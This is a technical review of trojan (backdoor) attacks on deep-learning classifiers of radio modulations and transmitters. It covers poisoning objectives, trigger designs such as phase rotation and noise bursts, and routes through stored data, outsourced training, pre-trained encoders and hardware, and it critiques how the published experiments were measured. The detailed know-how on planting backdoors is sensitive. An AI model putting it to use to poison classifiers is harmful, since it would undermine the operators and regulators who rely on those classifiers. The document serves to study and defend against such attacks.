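# Trojan triggers in deep-learning classifiers of radio signals and emitters

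## How radio classifiers work and what a trojan does to them

A radio classifier is a program that labels a short recording of a radio signal. The label may identify the individual transmitter or the signal's modulation, which is the way the transmitter encodes data onto a radio wave. Regulators use these programs to trace interference, and armed forces use them to sort the signals they intercept. For decades, engineers wrote the classification rules by hand, using statistics they knew differed between kinds of signal. Since the mid-2010s, many have instead trained deep neural networks on the raw recordings.

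Such a network learns its rules during training, and people cannot easily inspect them afterwards. Someone who tampers with the training can therefore add a hidden rule that gives any signal with a chosen feature the label the attacker wants, while ordinary signals still get their usual labels. The hidden rule is a trojan, and the chosen feature is its trigger. A trojan is also called a backdoor, as in the title of *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026).

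### IQ samples

A receiver measures the radio wave at regular intervals and stores each measurement, or sample, as two numbers, I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature). Engineers write the pair as a complex number, I + jQ, where j is the square root of −1, or plot it as a point with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis. The point's distance from the origin, √(I² + Q²), is the signal's amplitude at that instant, and its angle from the I axis is the phase. A sample with I = 0.6 and Q = 0.8 has an amplitude of 1 and a phase of about 53°.

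A digital transmitter sends data by moving this point between agreed positions. BPSK (binary phase-shift keying) has two positions, at equal distances on opposite sides of the centre. Each carries one bit, and moving from one to the other changes the phase by 180° but leaves the amplitude the same. QAM16 (quadrature amplitude modulation) has sixteen positions in a four-by-four square grid. Each carries four bits, and both amplitude and phase vary, with the corner positions three times as far from the centre as the inner ones. 8PSK, which appears often in the attack literature, has eight positions spaced evenly around a circle. Each stay at a position is called a symbol. Transmitters smooth the jumps between symbols to keep the signal inside its band, so a real recording traces curves between the positions.

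O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, gave a neural network these samples with almost no preparation, as a table of two rows (I and Q) and 128 columns, enough for 8 to 16 symbols. Their network slides small filters along the table, combines the results over several layers and outputs a probability for each of 11 modulations. The modulation with the highest probability becomes the label. Even on strong signals, the network labelled some 8PSK segments as QPSK, a four-position scheme, because all four QPSK positions are also 8PSK positions and a short run of 8PSK data may use only those. Any measure of a trojan has to allow for the errors that an untampered classifier makes.

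### Naming a modulation and naming a transmitter

Emitter identification uses the same samples, but the label is the transmitter that sent them. BPSK and QAM16 differ greatly by design, while two transmitters of the same model sending the same modulation differ only in small manufacturing faults, which make up the RF fingerprint. In *ORACLE*, Sankhe, Belgiovine and colleagues (2018) had 16 radios of one model send WiFi frames with identical addresses. Their network told the radios apart with 99% accuracy from 128-sample segments, as long as the surroundings stayed the same.

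Several faults contribute. Every transmitter makes its carrier wave with an oscillator, and no two oscillators run at exactly the same frequency. The mismatch between the transmitter's and receiver's oscillators makes the received points rotate steadily about the centre. *Replicating the Signature* (2026) distinguishes this carrier frequency offset from phase offset, which turns the points by a fixed angle.

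IQ imbalance comes from the two parallel circuits that carry I and Q. If their gains differ, or if they are not exactly 90° apart in phase, the grid of points becomes stretched or skewed. Sankhe and colleagues write the distorted signal as

$$s_d(t) = \mu\, s(t) + \nu\, s^*(t),$$

where s(t) is the intended signal, s*(t) is its mirror image (the same samples with the sign of Q reversed), and the complex numbers μ and ν depend on the two mismatches. A perfect transmitter has μ = 1 and ν = 0. Amplifier nonlinearity is different again, because it depends on how hard the transmitter is working. An amplifier near the top of its range stops raising its output in proportion to its input, so it distorts the outer points of QAM16 more than the inner ones; *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (2026) notes that the distortion affects phase as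 well as amplitude.

Some of what a classifier uses as a fingerprint comes from outside the transmitter. Frequency offset is the difference between the transmitter's and receiver's oscillators, so a second receiver will measure a different value for the same transmitter. This is one reason Sankhe and colleagues concentrated on IQ imbalance and on DC offset, a leak of the oscillator's own tone into the output. *WiSig* (Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric, 2021) adds that the receiver's own manufacturing faults and the surroundings also affect every recording, and that a trained network easily confuses these effects with the transmitter's.

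### From the transmitter to the recording

A simple equation covers most of what happens on the way:

$$r(t) = e^{\,j(2\pi \Delta f\, t + \phi)} \sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i\, x(t-\tau_i) \; + \; n(t)$$

Here x(t) is the signal that leaves the transmitter, including the transmitter's own faults, and r(t) is the signal that the receiver records. The wave reaches the receiver along L paths, one of which may be direct while the others reflect off walls or vehicles. Path i delays the signal by τᵢ and multiplies it by a complex number hᵢ, which sets the strength and phase shift of that copy. The sum of the delayed copies is a convolution, written h ∗ x. The factor in front rotates this sum by an angle that grows with the time t, where φ is the fixed phase offset in radians and Δf is the carrier frequency offset in hertz. Noise, n(t), is then added. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint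 Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) includes the same terms and adds the receiver's own amplifier and IQ imbalance. The 2016 modulation experiments extended the model differently, letting both the frequency offset and the sampling clock drift at random.

The rotation can be large even within one segment. In *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017) used laboratory radios at 900 MHz whose oscillators hold their frequency to about two parts per million. A mismatch of that size is 1,800 Hz, which rotates the phase by about 83° over a 128-sample segment recorded at a million samples per second. O'Shea and his co-authors fitted the radios with much steadier clocks, accurate to roughly 75 parts per billion, which reduce the rotation to about 3°. Clock quality can therefore determine how closely a laboratory test resembles field conditions,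 especially when the trigger is itself a phase rotation, as in one early attack. Echoes also shift the signal in time. If a reflected path is 300 metres longer than the direct one, the echo arrives a microsecond late, which is one sample at this rate.

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the signal with the power of the noise, n(t), on a logarithmic scale. At 20 dB the signal has a hundred times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −20 dB the noise has a hundred times the power of the signal.

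The equation also shows where an experimenter can insert a trigger. Editing a stored recording changes r(t) directly, after the signal has passed through the channel. In a simulation, the experimenter adds the trigger to x(t), and software then applies the chosen channel, offset and noise. The trigger passes through a real channel and a real receiver only if a transmitter sends the altered x(t). *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) makes a similar distinction for a related kind of attack, between attackers with direct access to the classifier's input and attackers who have to transmit. It found that receiver effects can considerably hinder a transmitted attack.

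### The two aims of a trojan

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, define the attack by two aims that the attacker must balance. The classifier should give the target label to signals with the trigger, whatever their true class. It should also lose as little accuracy as possible on signals without the trigger, because a visible drop could lead someone to inspect the classifier.

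Both aims fit into one training objective. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to make a total loss small. The usual loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the example's label, so a confident correct answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Write f(x; θ) for the network's output, T(x) for signal x with the trigger added and y_t for the target label. A trojaned network then results from

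$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\in D_{\text{altered}}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x);\theta),\,y_t\big).$$

The sum over D_clean, the untouched examples, preserves normal accuracy. The sum over D_altered, the examples that the attacker has changed, ties the trigger to the target label. Whoever runs the training need not know that the objective has two parts. The altered examples sit in the training set with y_t as their label, and the ordinary procedure adds their losses to all the others. (In a clean-label attack they carried that label from the start, and the attacker changes only the signal.)

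The logarithm in the loss roughly explains why a small number of altered examples can be enough to implant a trojan. An example whose label gets a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while an altered example whose false label gets a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, more than forty times as much. Early in training, the altered examples therefore have a large influence relative to their number, and the one feature they share is the trigger. If no clean example has that feature, the network can learn to respond to it without doing worse on any clean example. The argument weakens when clean signals often contain something similar, because responding to the trigger then also reduces accuracy on those signals.

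### Measuring a trojan

Three figures describe most published attacks, and an invented example shows how to compute them. Suppose a classifier distinguishes BPSK, 8PSK and QAM16, and its training set has 1,000 segments of each. An attacker wants the classifier to label other signals as 8PSK, the target class, so he adds a trigger to 150 segments of BPSK and QAM16 and relabels them 8PSK. After training, a tester runs 100 clean segments of each class through the network, then 100 triggered segments each of BPSK and QAM16.

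| Test segments | Labelled BPSK | Labelled 8PSK (target) | Labelled QAM16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK, clean | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| 8PSK, clean | 1 | 92 | 7 |
| QAM16, clean | 0 | 9 | 91 |
| BPSK, triggered | 14 | 84 | 2 |
| QAM16, triggered | 1 | 96 | 3 |

Clean accuracy is the share of clean segments that the classifier labels correctly, here 97 + 92 + 91 out of 300, or 93.3%. It is useful mainly in comparison with the accuracy of the same network trained on unaltered data. If that network gets 283 of the 300 right, or 94.3%, the trojan has lowered accuracy by one percentage point, which few users would notice. The attack success rate is the share of triggered segments that receive the target label, here 84 + 96 out of 200, or 90%. The poisoning rate is 150 out of 3,000, or 5%. Counting only the two classes under attack would give 7.5%, so poisoning rates are hard to compare across papers unless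 each paper states its denominator.

The success rate can also easily overstate the trigger's effect. The table omits triggered 8PSK segments because they would get the label 8PSK anyway. Even without a trigger, the classifier labeled 11 of the 200 clean BPSK and QAM16 segments as 8PSK, so the baseline is 5.5%. With two classes and a signal buried in noise, blind guessing would give the target label about half the time.

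A further check is to run the triggered segments through an untampered network. If that network also labels most of them 8PSK, the trigger itself makes the signals resemble 8PSK, and the mislabeling can't be attributed to the poisoning. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu define accuracies for an untampered network on clean signals and for a trojaned network on clean and on triggered signals, but not for an untampered network on triggered signals.

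### Attacks that resemble a trojan

An adversarial example also makes a classifier give a wrong label, but without any tampering with its training. Flowers and colleagues explain that training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed data, whereas an adversarial attacker adjusts the input to raise the loss while the parameters stay fixed. Usually each input needs its own adjustment, but a universal perturbation is one fixed waveform that the attacker can add to any signal, so from outside it looks very much like a trigger. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such waveforms against a system that identifies LoRa devices (low-power, long-range radios). They computed the waveforms on a substitute network, and the real system mislabeled 81.7% of packets even though the attacker knew almost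 nothing about it. A trigger should not work on a network that someone else has trained on clean data, so testing on such a network is a practical way to tell the two apart. Retraining from trusted data removes a trojan but not the weakness to adversarial examples.

Jamming needs no access to the classifier or its training. The jammer transmits enough interference to spoil reception, usually for every receiver in range. Someone using a trojan, by contrast, normally wants their own message to get through. Flowers and colleagues judge attacks partly by the bit error rate at the intended receiver, because a signal that fools an eavesdropper is of little use to its sender if the intended receiver cannot decode it. It makes sense to judge triggers by the same standard.

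An attacker can also impersonate another device by shaping transmissions to reproduce its hardware faults. *Replicating the Signature* describes such an attack. The classifier works as designed, detecting the features of device A and labeling the signal "device A". A trojan in an emitter classifier could produce the same label for a signal with none of A's features. The term "backdoor" can mislead here, because *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) uses it for a way into a system that ordinary training leaves open, without any poisoning.

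### The data sets

Four public data sets recur in this field. Two of them label modulations and two label transmitters.

| Data set | Classes | Segment length | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadioML 2016.10a | 11 modulations | 128 samples | 220,000 segments, −20 to +18 dB | Simulation |
| RadioML 2018.01A | 24 modulations | 1,024 samples | Over 2.5 million segments, −20 to +30 dB | Simulation, at least for the most part |
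| ORACLE | 16 radios of one model | 128 samples in the original experiments | Over 20 million samples per radio | Over the air, plus a separate set sent by cable |
| WiSig | 174 WiFi transmitters | 256 samples | About 10 million packets | Over the air |

The signals in RadioML 2016.10a are simulated rather than recorded over the air. *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) describes how software modulated the works of Shakespeare and a podcast episode, then added simulated clock drift, fading and noise. The dataset has 1,000 segments of each modulation at each of 20 noise levels. O'Shea and West scaled every segment to the same energy so that classifiers can't use overall signal strength as a clue.

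The public RadioML 2018.01A file appears to contain simulated signals, although DeepSig, which distributes both RadioML sets, describes it as a mixture of simulated channel effects and over-the-air recordings. In the original paper on the dataset, O'Shea and colleagues report simulated signals from −20 to +30 dB and, separately, 1.44 million segments recorded over the air, all at roughly 10 dB. *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* (2020) counts 1,572,864 examples in the public file without the negative SNRs, which is exactly 4,096 for each of 24 modulations at each of 16 levels from 0 to 30 dB. This even distribution suggests simulation, since recordings made at roughly 10 dB could not provide the examples at higher SNRs. An attack tested on this file is therefore best treated as tested on simulated signals unless there is evidence otherwise.

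The over-the-air recordings were made under favorable conditions, with two radios almost side by side indoors. Even so, the best network trained on simulated signals fell from 94% accuracy on simulated tests to 87% on the recordings. DeepSig now offers its RadioML sets for historical and educational use and advises researchers to build new ones from real data. Both sets are still common benchmarks, for instance in *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026).

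ORACLE consists of real transmissions, recorded in favorable conditions. According to GENESYS Lab's *Datasets for RF Fingerprinting of Bit-similar USRP X310 Radios*, one fixed receiver recorded all 16 transmitters in an open area with few reflections, at distances from 2 to 62 feet. For the cable set, the experimenters deliberately imposed 16 levels of IQ imbalance. Researchers still train on the over-the-air part, as in *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026).

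WiSig has more variety. Hanna and colleagues recorded ordinary WiFi cards with 41 receivers on four days in March 2021, in a room where the radios form a grid about a metre apart. All the transmitters used the same false network address so that a classifier could not identify them by it. Most paths were in direct line of sight, and the SNR stayed above 10 dB. The set comes in two versions, one as recorded and one after equalisation, which estimates the channel from a known part of each packet and corrects for its effect. The full set is large, and UCLA's *WiSig* page recommends smaller extracts. One of these, ManySig, has 6 transmitters and 12 receivers, while ManyTx has 150 transmitters and 18 receivers, so results reported "on WiSig" in two papers may come from tasks of very different difficulty.

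## How an attacker could reach the training data or the model

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu warn that a trojan planted in a public data set would pass to every system that later trained on it. They also write that an attacker could act during the collection of new data, through crowdsourced recordings, through an infected model that somebody reuses as a starting point, or during the manufacture of the hardware. Later work adds a route through companies that train models for customers. The routes differ in whether the attacker must control the signals, their labels, the training procedure, or the victim's receiver.

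### Altering a stored data set

The most direct method is to edit files of IQ samples. The attacker needs write access to the recordings, and usually to the labels, but does not need to interfere with training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting*, assume a victim who keeps emitter recordings in cloud storage. Their attacker alters 10% of the recordings and has no access to the network or its loss function. The paper's diagram of the attack appears to show the altered recordings relabelled as the target device. The attacker trains a substitute network on the altered portion to decide where in a segment to put the trigger. In most tests, the victim's trained classifier gave the target label to over 97% of triggered signals. The researchers added the triggers to recorded data and did not send them by radio.

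*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* calls this kind of editing impractical in a well-defended system. Security monitoring may detect the access, operators who suspect tampering can restore a clean copy, and the stored samples may have been rescaled, which complicates the attacker's changes. These objections are reasonable for a private archive, though the paper raises them while proposing a different attack. They are much weaker for a public data set, because its publisher doesn't need to break in and there may be no older copy to restore.

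Editing the training data leaves good evidence. The altered samples stay in the file, and a checksum recorded before the tampering will no longer match. False modulation labels can also contradict the samples they describe. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2023) points out that the older hand-designed statistics barely change when the IQ plot is rotated. A check based on them would therefore identify a rotated QAM16 signal as QAM16 even if the file listed it as 8PSK. Emitter labels are harder to check, because no formula gives the identity of a transmitter. The checker needs the original collection log, or other recordings known to come from the same device.

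### Sending poisoned signals, and why labels matter

An outsider with only a transmitter can put a trigger into signals that an organisation records off the air for a training set, but normally can't choose their labels. An analyst will still label a QAM16 signal with an odd phase shift as QAM16, and the network then learns to ignore the phase shift. To get QAM16 signals carrying the trigger classified as 8PSK later, the attacker would have to transmit genuine 8PSK with the trigger during collection and hope that the network learns to associate the trigger with 8PSK.

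The restriction is tighter for emitter identification because the analyst labels each recording with the device that sent it, so the triggered recordings have to come from the target device. An attacker can try to tie a trigger to their own radio, but to tie it to someone else's, they would have to control that radio during data collection.

An attack under these conditions is a clean-label attack, which is difficult because of how the loss function drives training. When a label is false, the high loss pushes the network to learn the trigger. A real 8PSK segment labelled 8PSK soon has a low loss anyway, so learning the trigger as well would reduce it little further. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains more generally that without false labels the network does not have to use the trigger, and that methods designed for changed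 labels stop working. The advantage for the attacker, as Kirci and Gursoy (2025) note in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, is that an inspector checking the training data finds no wrong labels to arouse suspicion.

The 2021 survey lists three ways around this difficulty: use a very strong trigger, weaken the features the network normally uses to recognise the target class, or make training examples collide with other signals inside the network. Huang and colleagues used the third. They took segments of BPSK, their target class, and computed a tiny change to each one so that the network's internal features resembled those of an 8PSK segment carrying the trigger. The altered segments still look like BPSK on an IQ plot, and their labels are correct. This attacker does not need to change labels, but does need a trained network to compute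 the changes and control over a large share of the data. The altered segments made up 40% of the target class and a fifth of the whole training set. Huang and colleagues also made the changes directly in a file of simulated signals. A transmitter would have to deliver them through noise and a channel that alter every sample.

*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* describes an attacker who alters signals before they leave the transmitter, by driving its amplifier into distortion, and so doesn't need to edit stored samples. The attacker must still change the labels of the altered signals to the target class, which takes the same inside access as the previous attack. The experiment was entirely simulated. Neither attack shows what someone with only a transmitter could do.

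Most published attacks change labels and therefore assume an insider, or an intruder with an insider's access. An outsider can sometimes control the labels too. Contributors to a crowdsourced data set supply both the signals and the labels. If a collector labels packets automatically by the network address in each one, an attacker can choose the label by transmitting a chosen address. Where analysts assign the labels themselves, as one would expect for a military signal library, an attacker who controls only a transmitter would have difficulty controlling the labels.

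An attacker who poisons the training data by transmitting signals that are then collected leaves no record of an intrusion, and the labels are correct. An investigator has only the recordings to examine, and might look for a feature that appears in one class and only in signals received at particular times or from one direction.

### Corrupting outsourced training

Some developers pay a provider to train their model. The developer uploads the network design and the labelled recordings, and gets back a finished model. In Tang, Zhao and colleagues' *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger* (2024), the attacker is an employee of the provider who can alter the recordings, set the number of training rounds and rewrite the loss function. Rewriting the loss function lets the attacker train the trigger together with the network, which somebody who can only edit data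 cannot do. The developer tests the returned model on private data, finds normal accuracy and accepts it. Tang and colleagues report attack success rates above 99.2%, while accuracy on signals without the trigger falls by less than 0.6%.

They test one version in which the employee can change labels and one in which the employee cannot. The restriction in the second version looks a little artificial. The loss function compares the network's output with the label, so anyone who rewrites it could make it reward the target label whenever the trigger is present.

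The attacker also needs extensive access when using the trojan. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker has compromised the receiver, for instance by luring its user into installing malware, and can insert the trigger into the samples after reception. One passage in their paper instead describes compromising the transmitter. An intruder who can rewrite everything a receiver records could do plenty of damage without a trojan. The trojan mainly makes the damage harder to notice and trace.

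The developer's own copy of the data stays clean, so inspecting it won't reveal the attack. The evidence is in the provider's altered copy, training code and logs, and in the model itself. The developer could retrain on the original data to get a clean network for comparison, but this may be unrealistic if the developer outsourced training to save money.

### Publishing a trojaned pre-trained model

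Because labelled recordings of transmitters are much scarcer than unlabelled ones, researchers have begun to train encoders on unlabelled signals alone. An encoder is a network that turns each signal segment into a list of numbers called a representation. A user downloads the encoder and trains a small classifier on top of it with a modest number of labelled recordings from their own devices. This sounds safer than outsourcing because the user doesn't have to share their data.

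*Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who downloads a clean pre-trained encoder, retrains it to add a backdoor, and publishes the result as an improved version. The attacker has no access to the victim's recordings, labels or training, and does not know which devices the victim wants to identify.

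The method depends on the victim's classifier seeing only the representation, never the signal. Suppose the encoder gives the same list of numbers for every signal that contains a certain trigger. The classifier then receives an identical input each time and returns an identical label, whatever the signal was. So the attacker picks a set of triggers, picks a representation for each, and trains the encoder to connect them. Write E₀ for the original encoder, E for the trojaned one, tⱼ for trigger number j and rⱼ for the representation chosen for it. Apart from constant factors, the training minimises

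$$\sum_{x\in D_{\text{clean}}}\big\lVert E(x)-E_0(x)\big\rVert^2\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{8}\,\sum_{x\in D_j}\big\lVert E(x+t_j)-r_j\big\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum keeps the new encoder's output close to the old one's on ordinary signals, so classifiers built on it still work. The second pulls the output for every signal with trigger j towards rⱼ, where Dⱼ is the group of training signals that carry that trigger. Neither sum uses labels, so the attacker can train on unlabelled recordings of other devices, with triggers in 10% of them. To justify using other devices' recordings, Zhao and colleagues plot two data sets. The raw samples form clearly separate groups, but their representations lie much closer together, so behaviour taught on one set may carry over to another.

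Each trigger is a 48-sample burst of random noise in a 256-sample segment. The bursts are about 22 dB weaker than the signal, and some are sign-reversed copies of others. The attacker wants the eight triggers to lead to eight different devices but doesn't know where the victim's classifier will draw its boundaries, so Zhao and colleagues spread the representations out. One is all zeros, another is a repeated constant, and the rest are cosine waves of different frequencies and sizes, some of them inverted. The attacker fixes these representations, but the victim's training determines which device each one leads to. If r₃ falls in the region assigned to device 5, the classifier labels signals with trigger 3 as device 5.

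The tests cover nine encoders and five data sets of real WiFi and LoRa transmissions. Five of the encoders read raw samples, and four read spectrograms (pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time). The experimenters added the triggers to the recordings by computer.

| Data set | Devices | Triggered signals given a wrong label | Errors from blind guessing | Devices reached by the 8 triggers |
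|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE (WiFi) | 16 | 91–94% | 94% | 2–8 |
| CORES (WiFi) | 58 | 87–97% | 98% | 3–8 |
| WiSig (WiFi) | 130 | 90–99% | 99% | 5–8 |
| NetSTAR (LoRa) | 10 | 73–90% | 90% | 3–7 |
| The group's own (LoRa) | 10 | 89–91% | 90% | 3–5 |

Across all 45 combinations, between 73% and 99% of triggered signals got a wrong label. This is an untargeted success rate, which counts any wrong label as a success. It should be compared with the guessing column, which is computed here from the number of devices, assuming equal numbers of signals from each. With ten devices, a classifier that guesses blindly is wrong 90% of the time, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They rightly describe this as a complete breakdown in reliability, but the error rate can't show whether the labels are random or chosen by the attacker. A trigger that sent every signal to device 5 would also produce a 90%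 error rate, because only device 5's own signals would be labelled correctly.

The last column, which the paper reports as a ratio from 0.25 to 1.00, shows that the eight triggers led to between two and eight different devices. The average was highest on WiSig, at seven. On the group's own LoRa set it was 3.9, below the 5.7 expected if each trigger led to one of ten devices at random, so several triggers were evidently leading to the same device. The paper gives no success rate for a target device chosen in advance, and the attacker it describes could hardly choose one, though an attacker might learn where each trigger leads by trying them on the finished classifier. The attack looks strong as a way to put a fingerprinting system out of action, but an attacker who needs radio A to pass for radio B must rely on one of at most eight triggers happening to lead to B.

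Two checks help show that the trojan causes the errors. The trigger noise lowered untampered encoders' accuracy by no more than 5.75%, so the triggers do little by themselves. On clean signals, most trojaned encoders came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy, and the largest loss was about 5.5 points. But some of the originals were already inaccurate. The weakest classified only 56% of clean signals correctly, and in such cases many of the errors counted as attack successes would have happened anyway.

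*Unveiling the Threat* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, keeps the main results and adds several tests. When the chosen representations were very close together, the triggers reached fewer devices, as expected. Short triggers reached slightly fewer devices when the encoder took spectrograms as input. In the conference paper, fine-tuning on clean data mostly failed to remove the trojan. The journal version also tests knowledge distillation as a defence, with very uneven results.

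Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack in an office of about 4.4 by 5.1 metres, with five LoRa devices at three positions. At the position nearest the receiver, clean accuracy was higher and the attack worked less well. They suggest that clearer signals reduce the trigger's influence. They describe recording the devices at each position but not transmitting the triggers, so the test concerns how signal quality affects a trigger written into the data. It does not show whether a burst of weak noise would still work as a trigger after passing through a real radio channel.

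A victim who inspects their own recordings will find nothing wrong, because the attacker altered the encoder file, not the recordings. Checking the file against a checksum published by the original developer would immediately show that it had changed. But if the attacker advertised it as an improved version, the victim would expect it to differ from the original.

### Tampering with hardware

Some classifiers run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu mention that an attacker could alter the FPGA code, but they test only the poisoning of training data. In principle, the attacker could alter the code after training, and so would need no training signals or labels and no influence over the loss. It would still require access to the chip's configuration, through the manufacturer, the supplier or whoever installs updates.

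A configuration that differs from the approved one would be evidence of tampering. Comparing the chip's labels with those of the original software on ordinary signals may not reveal the tampering, because a careful attacker would make the two disagree only when the trigger is present.

### What each route requires

The table lists what an attacker must control to plant the trojan and, under "Receiver", to activate it. Every route also requires the trigger to reach the classifier, either by radio or through tampering with the receiver.

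| Route | Signals | Labels | Training loss | Receiver | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a stored data set | Write access to recordings | Usually; clean-label versions do without | No | Only if the trigger cannot arrive by radio | Changed checksums, access logs, labels that contradict the samples |
| Sending poisoned signals during collection | A transmitter within range | Yes in the simulated attack; no in a clean-label attack | No | Only if the trigger cannot arrive by radio | Unusual recordings with correct labels |
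| Corrupting outsourced training | The customer's uploaded data | In one version of the attack | Yes | Yes, as published | The provider's altered data, code and logs; the model |
| Publishing a trojaned pre-trained model | Unlabelled recordings of other devices | No | For the encoder only | Only if the trigger cannot arrive by radio | An encoder file that differs from the original |
| Tampering with hardware (untested) | No | No | No | Access to the classifier's chip | A configuration that differs from the approved one |

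## Trojans in modulation classifiers: the experiments

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu built the first trojan in a radio classifier in 2019 by editing a stored data set, RadioML 2016.10a. They worked for the contractor Intelligent Automation, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They envisioned a receiver that uses a modulation classifier to admit only one permitted modulation. If that modulation is 8PSK, an intruder who sends QAM16 needs the classifier to label the signal 8PSK. Later designs leave the labels unchanged, use other kinds of trigger, or give the attacker control of the training.

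### The phase-rotation attack

The attacker picks QAM16 segments at random and turns every sample in them through the same angle θ:

$$\begin{pmatrix} I' \\ Q' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} I \\ Q \end{pmatrix}.$$

A 30° rotation moves the sample I = 0.6, Q = 0.8 to I = 0.92, Q = 0.39. Its amplitude stays at 1, and its phase falls from 53° to 23°. The attacker replaces the original segments with the rotated ones, changes their labels to 8PSK and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. The victim then trains on the file as usual. To use the trojan, the attacker transmits QAM16 rotated by the same angle and expects the classifier to label it 8PSK. The rotation adds no power, so it will not show in the receiver's SNR reading, and the intended recipient can reverse it before decoding the signal.

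Some angles, such as 90°, cannot work as triggers for QAM16 because its grid looks the same after a quarter turn. The rotated signals would be ordinary QAM16 with a wrong label, and the network would have no new feature to learn. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried a wide range of angles and write that a small one is enough, but they don't state in the text which angle they used for the main results.

Their main test had only two classes, 8PSK and QAM16. They trained on 80% of the segments, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. Poisoning 100 segments gave an attack success rate above 90% at every noise level in the data set, from −20 to +18 dB. They describe those 100 segments as 10% of all samples, which would be right if "all" means the 1,000 QAM16 segments at one noise level. Elsewhere they count 48 segments as 6%, which implies a total of 800, the number of training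 segments in one class. As a share of the training segments in both classes, 100 is about 6%.

In a second test with 400 poisoned segments, accuracy on clean signals was still very close to that of an untampered network at all SNRs. Ordinary validation is therefore unlikely to expose the lighter attack.

The success rates on very noisy signals deserve less weight than the others. At −20 dB a network can learn almost nothing from a segment, so it minimizes its loss by giving every such segment the more common label. Replacing 100 QAM16 segments with rotated ones labelled 8PSK makes 8PSK the more common label, with 900 training segments to QAM16's 700. A network that labelled every segment at this noise level 8PSK would have a success rate of 100% without responding to the rotation. Its clean accuracy would be 50%, the same as an untampered network gets by guessing, so comparing clean accuracies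 would not reveal the difference. The share of clean QAM16 segments labelled 8PSK would show whether this happened, but Davaslioglu and Sagduyu average their clean accuracy over both classes.

Having only two classes also helps the attacker at higher SNRs. A network that no longer classifies a signal as QAM16 can only label it 8PSK, whereas with all eleven modulations in the data set it could give any of ten wrong labels.

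No signal in the experiment passed through a radio. In the attack as described, the attacker rotates the signal before the channel and noise act on it. In the data set, every stored segment already contained simulated channel effects, and the rotation was applied afterwards. The 2019 tests varied the noise level but put no trigger through a channel, although *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* cites the 2019 work as having shown that a fading channel does not affect triggers. The order makes little difference for a plain rotation, because rotating a signal before or after a linear channel gives the same result, but this doesn't hold for triggers in general. A harder problem for a rotation trigger is that a receiver that does not know the carrier's phase may be unable to tell a deliberate rotation from an accidental one.

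The rotation did less well when *Physical Backdoor Attack* re-tested it on all eleven modulations, using simulated OFDM signals (orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing, which spreads data over many narrow carriers, as WiFi does). At 8 dB the rotation needed a poisoning rate of 12% to reach 95% success. With 5% poisoning, its success fell below 80% on the noisiest signals. The researchers were promoting a rival trigger, based on amplifier distortion, so they had no reason to tune the rotation carefully. Still, a drop in heavy noise is to be expected once the classifier has more than two classes to choose from.

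### The hidden clean-label attack

Huang and colleagues wanted the classifier to label 8PSK signals as BPSK without using any false labels in the training set. The trigger is a burst of random values that the attacker adds to consecutive samples at a random position in the 128-sample segment. The trigger is called "hidden" because it never appears in the training set.

The attack works on the network's features, the list of numbers that its inner layers compute from a segment before the last layer turns them into label probabilities. Write g(y) for the features of segment y. The attacker takes an 8PSK segment y_s and adds the burst t, then takes a BPSK segment y_t and looks for a small change p that gives it nearly the same features:

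$$\min_{p}\ \big\lVert g(y_s+t)-g(y_t+p)\big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |p_i|\le\delta \ \text{ for every sample } i.$$

A program adjusts p step by step to bring the two lists of features closer together. After each step, it cuts back any value that exceeds the limit δ, which Huang and colleagues set at 0.0001 in their example. The finished segment, y_t + p, goes into the training set under its true label, BPSK.

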